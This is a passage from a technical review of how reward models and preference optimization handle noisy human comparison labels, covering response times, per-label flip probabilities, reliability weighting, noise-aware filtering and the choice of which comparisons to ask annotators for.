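Xing looked at response times in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The true gaps were known and ranged from zero to three steps in either direction. For each of the 31,854 choices, Tavares and colleagues had recorded the response time and where the participant looked.

Larger gaps led to faster choices, as the drift-diffusion model predicts. The mean time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. Xing also measured how much a single trial revealed about the gap, in bits:

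| Evidence from one trial | About which bar was closer | About the size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | 0.33 | 0.0001 |
| Response time | – | 0.035 |

Because the experiment was symmetrical, each answer was equally common at every gap size, so a single choice carried almost no information about the size of the gap. Response time carried about a tenth as much information about the size as the choice carried about the direction.

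Participants' reliability varied sixfold, which corresponds to reward multipliers between 0.45 and 2.70. At a gap of one step, the least reliable participant would be right about 61% of the time and the most reliable about 94%. These differences could come from eyesight, effort or attention, but not from taste, since the question had a correct answer.

At a fixed gap, looking at one bar for an extra second was also associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as large as the increase from a full step in the gap. Looking longer may have made people favour a bar, or they may have looked longer at the bar they were already about to choose.

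Xing argues that response times can separate a near-tie from a large gap that the annotator failed to resolve. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because it varied the size of the gap but not how hard a gap of a given size was to see. Researchers could test the claim by showing some of the bars in low contrast and checking whether response times differ between a large, faint difference and a small, clear one with the same error rate.

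### Ranking comparisons within groups

Some annotators are slower than others, so *ResponseRank* groups comparisons, for example by annotator, and ranks them from fastest to slowest only within each group. An annotator who takes five times as long as a colleague on every comparison produces the same ranking.

The reward model then learns to reproduce each ranking. For two comparisons in a group, let $g_1$ be the predicted reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses in the faster one, and $g_2$ the same gap in the slower one. The method maximizes

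$$\frac{e^{g_1}}{e^{g_1}+e^{g_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{g_2}}{e^{g_2}+1}.$$

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero. This comparison is always ranked last, which pushes both predicted gaps above zero, so the model learns to prefer the chosen responses as well as to order the gaps. A group with only one comparison gives exactly the Bradley-Terry loss.

The first test of this used simulated data, with 50 training comparisons in five groups whose response times differed by a random factor. The table shows how often the trained models predicted new choices correctly.

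| Method | Choices without error | Bradley-Terry choices | Drift-diffusion choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no response times | 77.7% | 76.9% | 76.3% |
| Times ranked within groups | 82.1% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| Times ranked across all groups | 73.3% | 71.0% | 69.9% |

Ranking response times within groups needed only 61 to 83% of the data to match the Bradley-Terry model. Ranking everyone's times together was worse than ignoring them. The gain was smallest under drift-diffusion, the most realistic of the three simulations.

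The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on MultiPref, using one randomly chosen annotator's label per pair, and repeated the training 30 times. They tried several ways of ranking the comparisons and tested the resulting models on RewardBench 2.

| How comparisons were ranked | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| No ranking (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| At random | 47.7% |
| By response time | 47.2% |
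| By the annotator's stated strength | 53.2% |
| By agreement among four annotators | 55.6% |

Response time was no better than a random order. Stated strength gained 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The gain may be small partly because a third of the comparisons couldn't be paired with one of a different strength by the same annotator, so their ratings had no effect.

Agreement worked best, matching the final Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair needs four votes instead of one, so the method saves prompts and responses, not annotators' time. Using the same agreement scores as soft labels in a Bradley-Terry model gained only 0.5 points, less than the ranking gained from the same votes.

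But the higher score doesn't show that the model has separated the gap from the noise. A model that ranks comparisons by agreement treats all disagreement as a sign of a small gap, just as an equal-noise model does.

### Why slow answers are hard to interpret

MultiPref's response times cover much more than the choice itself, because they include the time annotators spent rating the strength of their preference, judging several qualities separately and giving reasons. The times mostly reflected how much there was to read. For a typical annotator, time had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the text but only −0.08 with agreement among annotators. Among texts of similar length, the correlation with agreement was only −0.05.

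Even a constant reading time can distort the estimated gap. In the earlier example of a small gap, the mean decision time was 0.92. If reading takes another 0.92 and the developer counts it as part of the decision, the ratio of average choice to time halves, and so does the estimated drift. Longer responses would then seem closer in quality than they are. Some versions of the drift-diffusion model include a separate term for the time spent taking in the options, but this term is harder to estimate for texts of very different lengths than for two tilted bars.

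Slow choices can also come from cautious annotators, who set a wider boundary and are more accurate as a result. *ResponseRank* cites evidence that people sometimes deliberate longer when they value both options highly, and that fatigue, boredom and financial incentives affect response times. People who know their speed counts may also change it on purpose.

An annotator who clicks without reading answers quickly and so appears to have a strong preference. A method that relies on response times will give that careless label extra weight. Grouping by annotator corrects for someone who is always fast, but not for someone who reads the first fifty pairs carefully and then rushes through the rest. A developer could group by session as well, but each group would then have fewer comparisons to rank.

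## Can a model estimate which individual labels are wrong?

Some methods estimate each label's flip probability, the chance that it was reversed, rather than a noise scale. Training can then use the label as it is, reduce its influence, drop it or reverse it.

### One flip rate for all labels

The earliest corrections for DPO use a single flip probability $\varepsilon$, which the developer has to supply. Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023, and Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed robust DPO (rDPO) in 2024. Xu and colleagues compare these methods by how hard each label pushes the language model towards the recorded winner. If $p$ is the model's current probability that the recorded winner is better, the push is

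$$\text{DPO: } 1-p, \qquad \text{cDPO: } 1-p-\varepsilon, \qquad \text{rDPO: } 1-p+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

cDPO stops pushing once $p$ reaches $1-\varepsilon$, which keeps the model from becoming certain of labels that may be wrong. rDPO pushes harder than DPO, to make up for flipped labels that push the wrong way. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, but random flips reverse a fifth of the labels, so A wins only 74% of them. With unlimited labels, DPO learns 74% and rDPO recovers the true 90%. cDPO learns 64%, because it weakens a preference that the flips have already weakened.

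In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) reversed 10 to 30% of labels at random and gave rDPO and cDPO the true reversal rate. rDPO produced better language models than DPO, and cDPO produced worse ones.

### A flip probability for each comparison

Xu and colleagues let $\varepsilon$ vary between comparisons. Their method, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), trains the language model to maximize the probability of the recorded labels after possible flips:

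$$\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)\big].$$

A logistic regression predicts the flip probability $\varepsilon$ from the two responses' length, perplexity (how improbable the text is under the language model) and implied reward. It uses the average of each property over the two responses and the size of the difference between them. Long or high-perplexity text may be harder to judge, and the difference in implied reward measures how clearly the model separates the responses. None of these features depends on which response won, so every vote on the same pair gets the same $\varepsilon$.

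The push towards the recorded winner becomes

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon}\,(1-p).$$

| Flip probability | Push if $p=0.9$ | Push if $p=0.5$ | Push if $p=0.1$ | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Kept |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.21 | Weakened |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignored |
| 0.8 | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.07 | Reversed |

The biggest change is for labels that contradict the model. When the model gives the recorded winner a probability $p$ of only 0.1, standard DPO pushes towards that response with strength 0.90, but a flip probability of 0.2 cuts this to 0.21. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the annotator really preferred the recorded winner is then 31%, and the strength of the push is the difference between this and the model's 10%. At a flip probability of 0.5, the label carries no information and has no effect. At 0.8, the label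 is probably reversed, so it pushes the model towards the recorded loser.

As with noise scales, the labels alone don't determine both the true choice rate and the flip rate. A response that wins 64% of its labels could have a true choice rate of 64% with no labels flipped, 73% with a fifth flipped, or 27% with four fifths flipped. FA-DPO narrows the possibilities by assuming that flips depend on the chosen features, and by starting from a language model trained as if the labels were correct.

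Xu and colleagues therefore begin training with a warm-up of ordinary DPO, relying on the observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize individual errors. The algorithm then alternates between updating the flip model and updating the language model, keeping the other fixed each time. In a test with 20% of labels reversed, accuracy was 97 to 99% with the warm-up and 77 to 85% without it.

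Xu and colleagues prove that FA-DPO learns the right preferences if the flip probabilities are correct, and that the flip model converges quickly if the preferences are correct. Neither theorem covers the practical case, in which both start out wrong.

### Injected and natural noise

Most of the evidence for FA-DPO comes from labels that the researchers reversed themselves. They gave every comparison a flip score with a randomly initialized logistic model of the same kind of features, and reversed those that scored above 0.8. They adjusted the model so that 10, 20, 30 or 40% of comparisons were reversed. In these tests FA-DPO could use only the length features, so its flip model didn't exactly match the one used to reverse the labels. The table shows how often a 1-billion-parameter model picked the better response on unaltered test pairs from UltraFeedback.

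| Method | 0% reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 61.8% | 58.6% | 55.4% | 51.9% |
| Best alternative at each rate | 70.8% | 65.9% | 61.7% | 56.9% | 54.1% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% |

FA-DPO does about as well with 40% of labels reversed as with 20%. This is less surprising given that the researchers reversed every label above the cut-off, so a flip model that finds the pattern can correct those labels. But an annotator who struggles with long responses is more likely to guess. The flip probability then rises to 0.5 at most, and the most FA-DPO can do is ignore the label.

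Only the tests without deliberately reversed labels concern natural noise, and the gains there are small. On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO was 2.3 points more accurate than the next-best method, but its responses won about as often as DPO's against the starting model (66.9% and 67.0%). On a second data set, HH_Golden, it led by 0.4 points on both measures. UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4, so their natural noise doesn't come from human annotators.

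The win rates are hard to interpret. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels reversed, DPO's accuracy was close to chance, but its responses still beat the starting model's 64% of the time.

### A weight for every label

A flip model can find only the errors that its features predict. The reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO) of Luo and colleagues instead gives each label its own weight $w$ between 0 and 1, which plays the role of $1-\varepsilon$ and does not depend on such features. If these weights were unconstrained, training could discount any label by lowering its weight. To prevent this, the method assumes that most labels are correct and penalizes every weight below 1.

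The algorithm first trains a language model with ordinary DPO. It then calculates each recorded winner's lead over the loser and divides it by a robust estimate of the leads' standard deviation. A label keeps a weight of exactly 1 unless the recorded winner trails by more than a threshold, which is 0.85 standard deviations in the language-model experiments. Beyond the threshold, the weight falls as the gap grows. On the first pass, it is 0.66 at 2 standard deviations and 0.58 at 4. The algorithm then retrains the model with the new weights and repeats the process. Because the penalty levels off, other settings allow a weight to reach 0, which reverses the label.

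Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, with some labels reversed at random. They used a Skywork reward model to compare its responses with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the unaltered labels. PLC-DPO, another 2026 method, uses a fixed rule to mix each label with its reversal.

| Method | 0% reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
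| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO, true rate known | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO, true rate known | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO performed well despite the reversed labels, but it was not very good at identifying them. It lowered the weights of about 30% of the reversed labels and 11 to 13% of the others. When the researchers reversed 10% of the labels, only about a quarter of the labels it down-weighted were reversed ones. When they reversed 30%, about half were. Some of the other down-weighted labels may have been wrong in the original data.

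PLC-DPO won just as often, although its corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than chance. Accurate detection therefore can't be the main reason these methods work. Both also beat DPO when the researchers hadn't reversed any labels. Luo and colleagues didn't run FA-DPO in this test, so we don't know how the two approaches compare.

### How much one label can reveal

Flipped labels are hard to identify partly because annotators also make ordinary errors of judgment. Suppose 10% of labels are flipped and we know the true reward gap for each pair. Even then, a label that favours the worse response may have been flipped, or the annotator may have misjudged the pair.

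| True reward gap | Chance that a label for the worse response is a flip |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 5 | 94% |

At a gap of 1, most such labels are honest errors that the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for. Reversing them would make annotators look more reliable than they are and exaggerate the gap. Luo and colleagues prove that, with one label per comparison, identifying every flip requires gaps that grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For 20,000 comparisons, that means a gap of about 10, at which people would almost never choose the worse response.

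In simulations where flips occurred only on pairs with gaps of at least 3.5, RW-DPO found 95% of the flips, and 91% of the labels it flagged were flips. So the method can find misclicks on obvious comparisons, but it can do little to identify wrong labels on close or difficult ones.

### Discarding labels that contradict their neighbours

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar texts as further evidence. Its method, SelectiveRM, trains on labels for single responses, such as "helpful" or "unhelpful", instead of comparisons. It matches recorded labels with the reward model's predictions. Each match has a penalty, which is low if the labeled text is similar to the text the prediction is for and the prediction is close to the label. The algorithm matches only a fixed share of the data, choosing the matches with the lowest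 total penalty, and the reward model doesn't learn from the labels left over.

To choose that share, the researchers estimate how many labels are wrong with Cleanlab, a software tool that looks for labels at odds with a classifier's predictions. They also used it to estimate the noise in five public data sets:

| Data set | Labels | Flagged by Cleanlab |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.4% |
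| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Cleanlab flagged 39% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, as possibly mislabeled. Nobody checked those labels against a known answer, so the share that annotators got wrong could be different.

Converting comparisons to single labels may also have inflated the HH-RLHF estimate. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training comparisons, exactly half the number of labels in the table, which suggests that the researchers labelled each chosen response good and each rejected one bad. If so, a good response that lost to a slightly better one would look mislabelled even though the annotator chose correctly. The three data sets with low estimates all have ratings of single responses, so they don't have this problem.

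Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM on those three after flipping labels at fixed rates. With 20% flipped, the reward model explained 31% of the variation in HelpSteer's test labels, up from 9% with ordinary training. Discarding labels alone raised the figure to 28%, and comparing texts alone raised it to 26%.

### Learning from a few trusted labels

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, adds a small set of trusted labels to help determine the noise in each example. The developer might get these labels from experts or repeated annotation.

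CleanRM predicts two error rates for each response: the chance $\mu$ that a truly good response gets a bad label, and the chance $\nu$ that a truly bad one gets a good label. If $r$ is 1 for a good label and 0 for a bad one, the corrected label is

$$\frac{r-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

If both error rates are 20%, a good label is corrected to 1.33 and a bad one to −0.33. Among truly good responses, 80% have a good label and 20% a bad one, so the corrected labels average exactly 1. CleanRM adjusts its predicted error rates until the corrected labels match the trusted labels on similar texts. It then trains the reward model with a loss that corrects for label errors as rDPO does, but with separate error rates for each example.

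The researchers treated 5% of the training labels as trusted and corrupted the rest, flipping each with a probability that depended on another reward model's predictions. CleanRM explained 34% of the variation in HelpSteer's test labels, compared with 29% for both SelectiveRM and the best rival that used trusted labels. When the researchers replaced the separate error rates with a single rate, the figure fell to 10%. This is good evidence that separate rates help when noise varies and a trusted sample is available. But the trusted labels were just original labels that the researchers had left unchanged, and the method doesn't yet handle comparisons.

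### Why structured errors escape a filter

Many filters flag a label as suspect if its loss is high, meaning the model gave it a low probability. This works when errors are rare and scattered. If 20% of the labels on some kind of pair are wrong, the model learns to give the correct choice a probability of 80%. A correct label then has a loss of 0.22 and a wrong one has a loss of 1.61, so the filter can flag the wrong ones.

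Now suppose that annotators reward irrelevant citations, so that 70% of the labels on pairs with such citations are wrong. The model learns to reward these citations too. Wrong labels then have a loss of 0.36 and correct ones a loss of 1.20, so the filter removes the correct labels. The filter can also miss errors on pairs that the model scores almost equally, because both possible labels have a loss of about 0.69.

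RW-DPO has the same weakness because it checks labels against a model trained on them. In one of its simulations, label flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. DPO learned reward weights about 34 degrees away from the true ones. RW-DPO reduced this angle only to 32 degrees, while training on correct labels gave an angle of 9 degrees.

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) studied structured errors in simulated control tasks. A scripted teacher compared clips of a moving robot and always picked the one with the higher true score. The researchers then reversed 10 to 40% of the labels, either at random or on particular kinds of pair, including pairs of similar clips, pairs that differed greatly in the force at the robot's joints, and near-ties, which the reward model scored almost equally. Some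 conditions combined near-ties with another kind.

They trained robots with RIME, a 2024 method that retains labels close to the reward model's predictions and reverses those that strongly contradict them. They also used three methods with no denoising. The table includes two of these, PEBBLE and RUNE, and shows average final scores on HalfCheetah, a running task, with 30% of labels reversed.

| Reversed labels | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE |
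|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 473 | 466 | 456 |
| Similar clips | 381 | 399 | 437 |
| Large differences in force | 440 | 307 | 370 |
| Near-ties | 182 | 322 | 413 |
| Similar clips and near-ties | 295 | 514 | 353 |

With random errors, the three methods did about equally well. With errors on near-ties, RIME did much worse than the two methods without a filter. It did best when the errors were on pairs with large differences in force, perhaps because such pairs are easy to recognize. Each score is an average of five runs, and individual runs often differed by more than 100 points.

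Li and colleagues report that RIME failed to come first among the four methods in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on a two-legged walking task and 56% on a four-legged one. A method no better or worse than its three rivals would fail to come first 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah figure is worse than chance. The published final scores are more favorable to RIME, which has the highest score under structured noise in 4 of 28 cases on HalfCheetah, 15 of 28 on the two-legged task and 20 of 28 on the four-legged one. A filter built for random errors can therefore do serious harm on some tasks, but the results don't show that it is usually worse than no filter.

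The near-tie condition also produces more wrong labels than ordinary difficulty would, because the researchers reversed every label below a cut-off. People who can't tell two options apart would still be right about half the time.

Errors on similar options can be fairly harmless. When a small vision-language model judged images of a pole balancing on a cart, 46% of its labels were wrong. Training on its labels gave a final score of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. Most of the model's mistakes involved nearly identical images, where choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

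Li and colleagues also used their knowledge of the kind of noise to train only on the pairs least likely to be mislabeled. In the two-legged task with errors on similar clips, this consistently beat RIME when they also knew the share of wrong labels. Developers, however, rarely know in advance where their annotators' errors fall.

### Minority views and hard but correct labels

A label can contradict the model's prediction because the annotator has different tastes or noticed something that others missed. Methods for finding wrong labels may remove both kinds of label.

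Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a detailed answer, 30% prefer a brief one, and nobody makes a mistake. A model that assumes a 20% flip probability infers that 83% of people prefer the detailed answer. If it assumes 30%, it infers that everyone does and that all the votes for the brief answer are errors. For this pair, a reward model with a single score per response would favour the detailed answer even if it assumed no flips. But assuming flips widens the gap between the two scores, which makes detail count for more when it conflicts with something else, such as accuracy.

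*CleanRM* illustrates noise with a similar case, in which one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy and reassurance. The example treats practical help as the true preference, so labels from annotators who value emotional support more count as noise. A trusted sample can correct mistakes that most annotators share, but the people who label that sample also decide which preferences count as mistakes.

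A correct label on a hard input is most likely to be mistaken for an error when a method compares it with the labels on similar texts. SelectiveRM assumes that responses with similar meanings deserve similar rewards. It treats two biographies that differ only in one date as almost identical, even if one of the dates is false. If an expert marks the biography with the false date as bad, that label contradicts all the labels on similar texts, so SelectiveRM may discard it even though it is the most informative label in the group. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on correct labels agreeing with the labels on similar texts more than wrong labels do.

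Luo and colleagues' method treats flagged labels more gently. In their language-model experiments, these labels kept weights above one half, so they still counted in their original direction, but less. This limits the damage when a flag is wrong, and at least half of the flags were wrong if only the labels that the researchers had reversed count as errors. However, it also means that correctly flagged labels still train the model in the wrong direction.

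We don't know how large the loss is in practice. All four methods were tested mainly on labels that had been deliberately reversed, and none of the tests tracked what happened to the votes of a known minority. Developers could check this by asking the same annotators to judge some of the flagged pairs again, which would separate misclicks from stable tastes, and by asking experts to settle disputes about facts.

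## Which comparisons should people be asked to make?

Noise scales, strength ratings and flip probabilities are meant to extract more information from labels that annotators have already given. Developers can also choose which comparisons to collect. Skipping the noisiest ones means fewer labels are needed, but those comparisons might improve a reward model the most.

### What a hard comparison costs

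Xing derives a minimum for the number of labels that any method needs to tell which of two options is better. If the better option leads by $\delta$, the attention multiplier (the inverse of the noise scale) is $\beta$, and the method may be wrong with probability at most $\alpha$, then

$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{(\beta\delta)^2}.$$

Halving either the attention multiplier or the gap therefore quadruples the minimum. The table compares this bound with the number of voters a simple majority needs, for a gap of 1 and a 5% chance of error.

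| Noise scale | Correct choices | Minimum for any method | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 62% | 13 | about 45 |
| 4 | 56% | 52 | about 170 |

A similar bound applies to learning a whole reward function. The total information in the labels limits what can be learned, and when the signal is weak, the information in each label scales with the square of the attention multiplier. A developer can move labels from hard pairs to easy ones, but choosing questions well doesn't reduce the number of labels that the hard pairs need.

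Many learning algorithms make matters worse by selecting the pairs whose outcomes are hardest to predict, often those with a predicted choice rate near 50%. If annotators are guessing on a pair, their labels are completely unpredictable, so the algorithm may select it even though the labels contain no information about the gap between the two responses.

### Uncertain for the learner, easy for the person

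Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, describe a robot learning how fast its owner wants it to move. If the owner might prefer any speed up to 10 metres per second, asking them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 would rule out half the range, but they can't see the difference. "Volume removal", a popular rule for choosing such questions, favours those expected to eliminate the most hypotheses. The researchers prove that a choice between two identical options gets the highest score under this rule.

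Their alternative is to maximize information gain, which equals

$$H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid \text{reward})\big].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. The first term is how unpredictable the answer is to the learner, and the second is how unpredictable it would still be if the learner knew the person's rewards. A good question has a high first term and a low second term.

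Suppose a learner thinks A and B are equally likely to be better, and knows the size of the gap and the noise scale:

| Gap | Noise scale | Correct choices | Learner's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 98% | 1 bit | 0.13 bits | 0.87 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 1 bit | 0.84 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 4 | 4 | 73% | 1 bit | 0.84 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 1 | 4 | 56% | 1 bit | 0.99 bits | 0.01 bits |

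The rule handles input-dependent noise correctly if the learner uses the correct noise scale. A learner that assumes a scale of 1 everywhere would predict a gain of 0.87 bits from the third question but get 0.16. Bıyık and colleagues make this assumption in their main model. They also describe an extension that learns a noise level for each user, but it applies that level to all of the user's questions.

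In the user studies, 15 people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated ball-tossing robot, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person saw 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. But volume removal is a weak baseline. With simulated users, information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing questions at random.

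The same framework gives a rule for when to stop. The developer decides how much information would justify asking each question, based on factors such as the time it takes to read two long responses, and stops when no remaining question is expected to provide that much.

### Variance that depends only on the gap

"Dueling bandit" algorithms choose two options at a time, observe which one wins, and try to keep showing good options while they learn. Their regret is the total amount by which the options they show fall short of the best one. Di, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, prove that their algorithm's regret grows roughly as

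$$d\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2} + d,$$

where $d$ is the number of features that describe an option and $\sigma_t^2 = p_t(1-p_t)$ is the variance of the label in round $t$. At a choice rate of 99%, this variance is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 at 50%. If every comparison were that clear, the main term would be a fifth of its largest possible value.

*Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) extends the idea to neural networks. Its method divides each label's contribution to the loss by the label's estimated variance, so a comparison with a 99% choice rate counts about 25 times as much as one with a 50% rate.

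Both papers describe high-variance comparisons as harder, but in their models the variance depends only on the reward gap, so a choice rate near 50% always means that the options are close in reward. The algorithms therefore assume equal noise in the sense used here, and they can't detect a large gap that people have trouble seeing.

### Letting people decline to choose

Annotators often know when they are guessing, and an interface can let them say so. Bıyık and colleagues add an "About Equal" button. In their model, the chance of choosing A is

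$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

where $\delta$ now stands for the smallest difference that people reliably notice. The chance of choosing B has the same form, and the remaining probability goes to "About Equal". With $\delta = 1$:

| Gap | Wrong choices without the button | Better option | About equal | Worse option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 38% | 12% |
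| 3 | 5% | 88% | 10% | 2% |

At a gap of 1, the button removes more than half of the wrong choices, but also some correct ones. In the simulations, it consistently reduced wrong answers. *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise* (Holladay, Javdani and colleagues, 2016) reports a user study in which the algorithm needed fewer questions when people could express uncertainty, with nearly the same accuracy.

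Two robotics papers tested whether people decline to choose at the right times. *DAPPER* (2025) fixed a target behaviour in advance, so each question had a correct answer. People called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. When they did choose, they were right over 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right once the difference was large enough. Had they guessed instead of declining, their accuracy on the most similar pairs could have been as low as 62%. *CLARIFY* (2025) also found that people gave clear answers more often, and were more accurate, as the difference in total reward between two clips grew.

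Both experiments varied how different the options were, but neither included large differences that are hard to see, where an "about equal" answer would be misleading. Holladay and colleagues labelled the button "About Equal" in one version and "I am not sure" in another. Their model treats either answer as evidence that the two options have nearly the same cost. That is reasonable for "about equal", but someone comparing two proofs may be unsure because they can't follow them, even if one is much worse than the other.

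An interface for comparing chatbot responses could offer both an "about equal" button and a "not sure" button. "About equal" would move the estimated gap between the responses towards zero, while "not sure" would raise the estimated noise and leave the gap unchanged. This would still fail when an annotator overlooks a false date and confidently calls the two responses equal.

### Letting users name what they can judge

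Before any comparisons begin, Sinaga and colleagues ask people which options they can judge reliably. They study preferential Bayesian optimization. Ordinary Bayesian optimization looks for the best of many options when each trial takes a lot of time or money. It usually relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar options have similar values and gives each estimate a margin of uncertainty. A query rule then uses the estimates to pick the next trial. In the preferential version, each trial is a choice between two options, so a chemist could search for a promising molecule by answering pairwise questions.

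The user starts by naming some reliable examples, which are options they expect to judge well. Kernel density estimation turns these into a map by placing a bump on each example and averaging the bumps:

$$\hat q(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\!\left(\frac{\lVert x - x_i\rVert}{h}\right).$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the examples, $k$ is the shape of the bump, $h$ is its width, and $d$ is the number of dimensions that describe an option. The noise variance is then

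$$s^2(x) = a\,e^{-\hat q(x)},$$

so it equals $a$ far from every example and falls where examples are dense. Thurstone's formula combines the variances of the two options in a comparison. Because the map comes from the user and not from the labels, it avoids the problem that choices reveal only the ratio of the gap to the noise.

Three query rules use the map. RAHBO scores an option by its estimated value, plus a bonus for uncertainty about that value, minus a penalty for noise. ANPEI scores an option by its expected improvement on the best one so far, minus a noise penalty. RAEUBO subtracts a noise penalty from each option in a pair, then scores the pair by the expected value of the better option. Without the penalties, these are the standard rules UCB, EI and EUBO, respectively.

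### An example on a line

Suppose a single number describes each molecule, and the chemist names three reliable examples at 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. Each example adds a triangular bump to the map, with height 1 at the example and falling to 0 at a distance of 1. At position 2.0, the bumps have heights 0.8, 1 and 0.8, so the map's value, their average, is 0.87 and, with $a = 1$, the noise variance is 0.42. At 2.8, the heights are 0, 0.2 and 0.4, which gives a variance of 0.82. At 5, all three heights are 0 and the variance is 1.

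For a small gap, comparing two molecules near 5 takes about 2.4 times as many labels as comparing two near 2. The table applies RAHBO to one candidate at each position, with the uncertainty counted twice, as in the experiments. The estimated values and uncertainties are invented.

| Position | Estimated value | Uncertainty | Score without penalty | Penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
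| 2.0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | −2.8 |
| 2.8 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.2 | −5.2 |
| 5.0 | 3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | −5.0 |

With a weight of 1, the rule still picks the promising but unfamiliar molecule, which scores 5. Raising the weight to 10 makes it pick the familiar molecule, which scores 2, even though that molecule's estimated value is only a third as high. Sinaga and colleagues use 10 in their experiments, taking it from earlier work on noisy optimization rather than deriving it from the number of labels a noisy comparison wastes.

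### Results for the noise map

The experiments used three standard mathematical test functions (Hartmann in three and four dimensions, and Ackley in six) and two sets of human preferences, about sushi and candy. The researchers ran each method 30 times, or 20 times on Ackley and candy. They measured the best value found and a risk-adjusted version that subtracts a multiple of the noise variance.

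RAHBO and RAEUBO consistently ranked above the standard rules on the risk-adjusted measure, while ANPEI did not. All the noise-aware rules usually selected less noisy pairs for comparison. When ranked by best value alone, the standard rules generally did better, except on the three-dimensional Hartmann function, where RAHBO came first. The paper shows these gains and losses as curves and ranks but doesn't list their sizes.

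The risk-adjusted result is partly built in, because the rule and the score both penalize noise. For sushi and candy, nobody knows the true noise, so the score also depends on the method's own map of the noise. If avoiding noisy questions made learning more efficient overall, the plain best value should have improved too, and it mostly didn't. A user who wants a good option they can judge confidently might still prefer the risk-adjusted choice.

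On both Hartmann functions, the search also converged faster when the reliable examples were closer to the best option, and on the three-dimensional one, more examples helped. The penalty draws the search towards the examples, so examples near the best option act as a hint about where to look. If a chemist's familiar molecules are far from the best one, the penalty pulls the search in the wrong direction. Sinaga and colleagues note the resemblance to methods in which users say directly where they expect good options to be. To separate the effect of the hint from the benefit of asking where the user is reliable, researchers could apply the same penalty to a simulated user who is equally reliable everywhere. Any speed-up that remained would come from the hint.

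The map stays fixed throughout the search, so the user's answers can't correct it if they misjudge their own expertise or gain experience along the way. The map also has less effect as the number of dimensions grows. With bumps of height 1 and width 1.5, it can lower the noise variance by at most 49% in one dimension and 8% in six. The method's guarantee weakens too. For a smooth map, halving the squared error takes about 2.4 times as many examples in one dimension and 5.7 times as many in six. On the six-dimensional test, RAEUBO remained competitive, but the other two noise-aware rules got considerably worse. Language models' representations of text have far more than six dimensions, so the method would need a much simpler description of the responses, such as their subject and length.

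RAEUBO's slowness may also limit its use with people. On the sushi data, it took about nine minutes to choose each question, while RAHBO took 45 seconds.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

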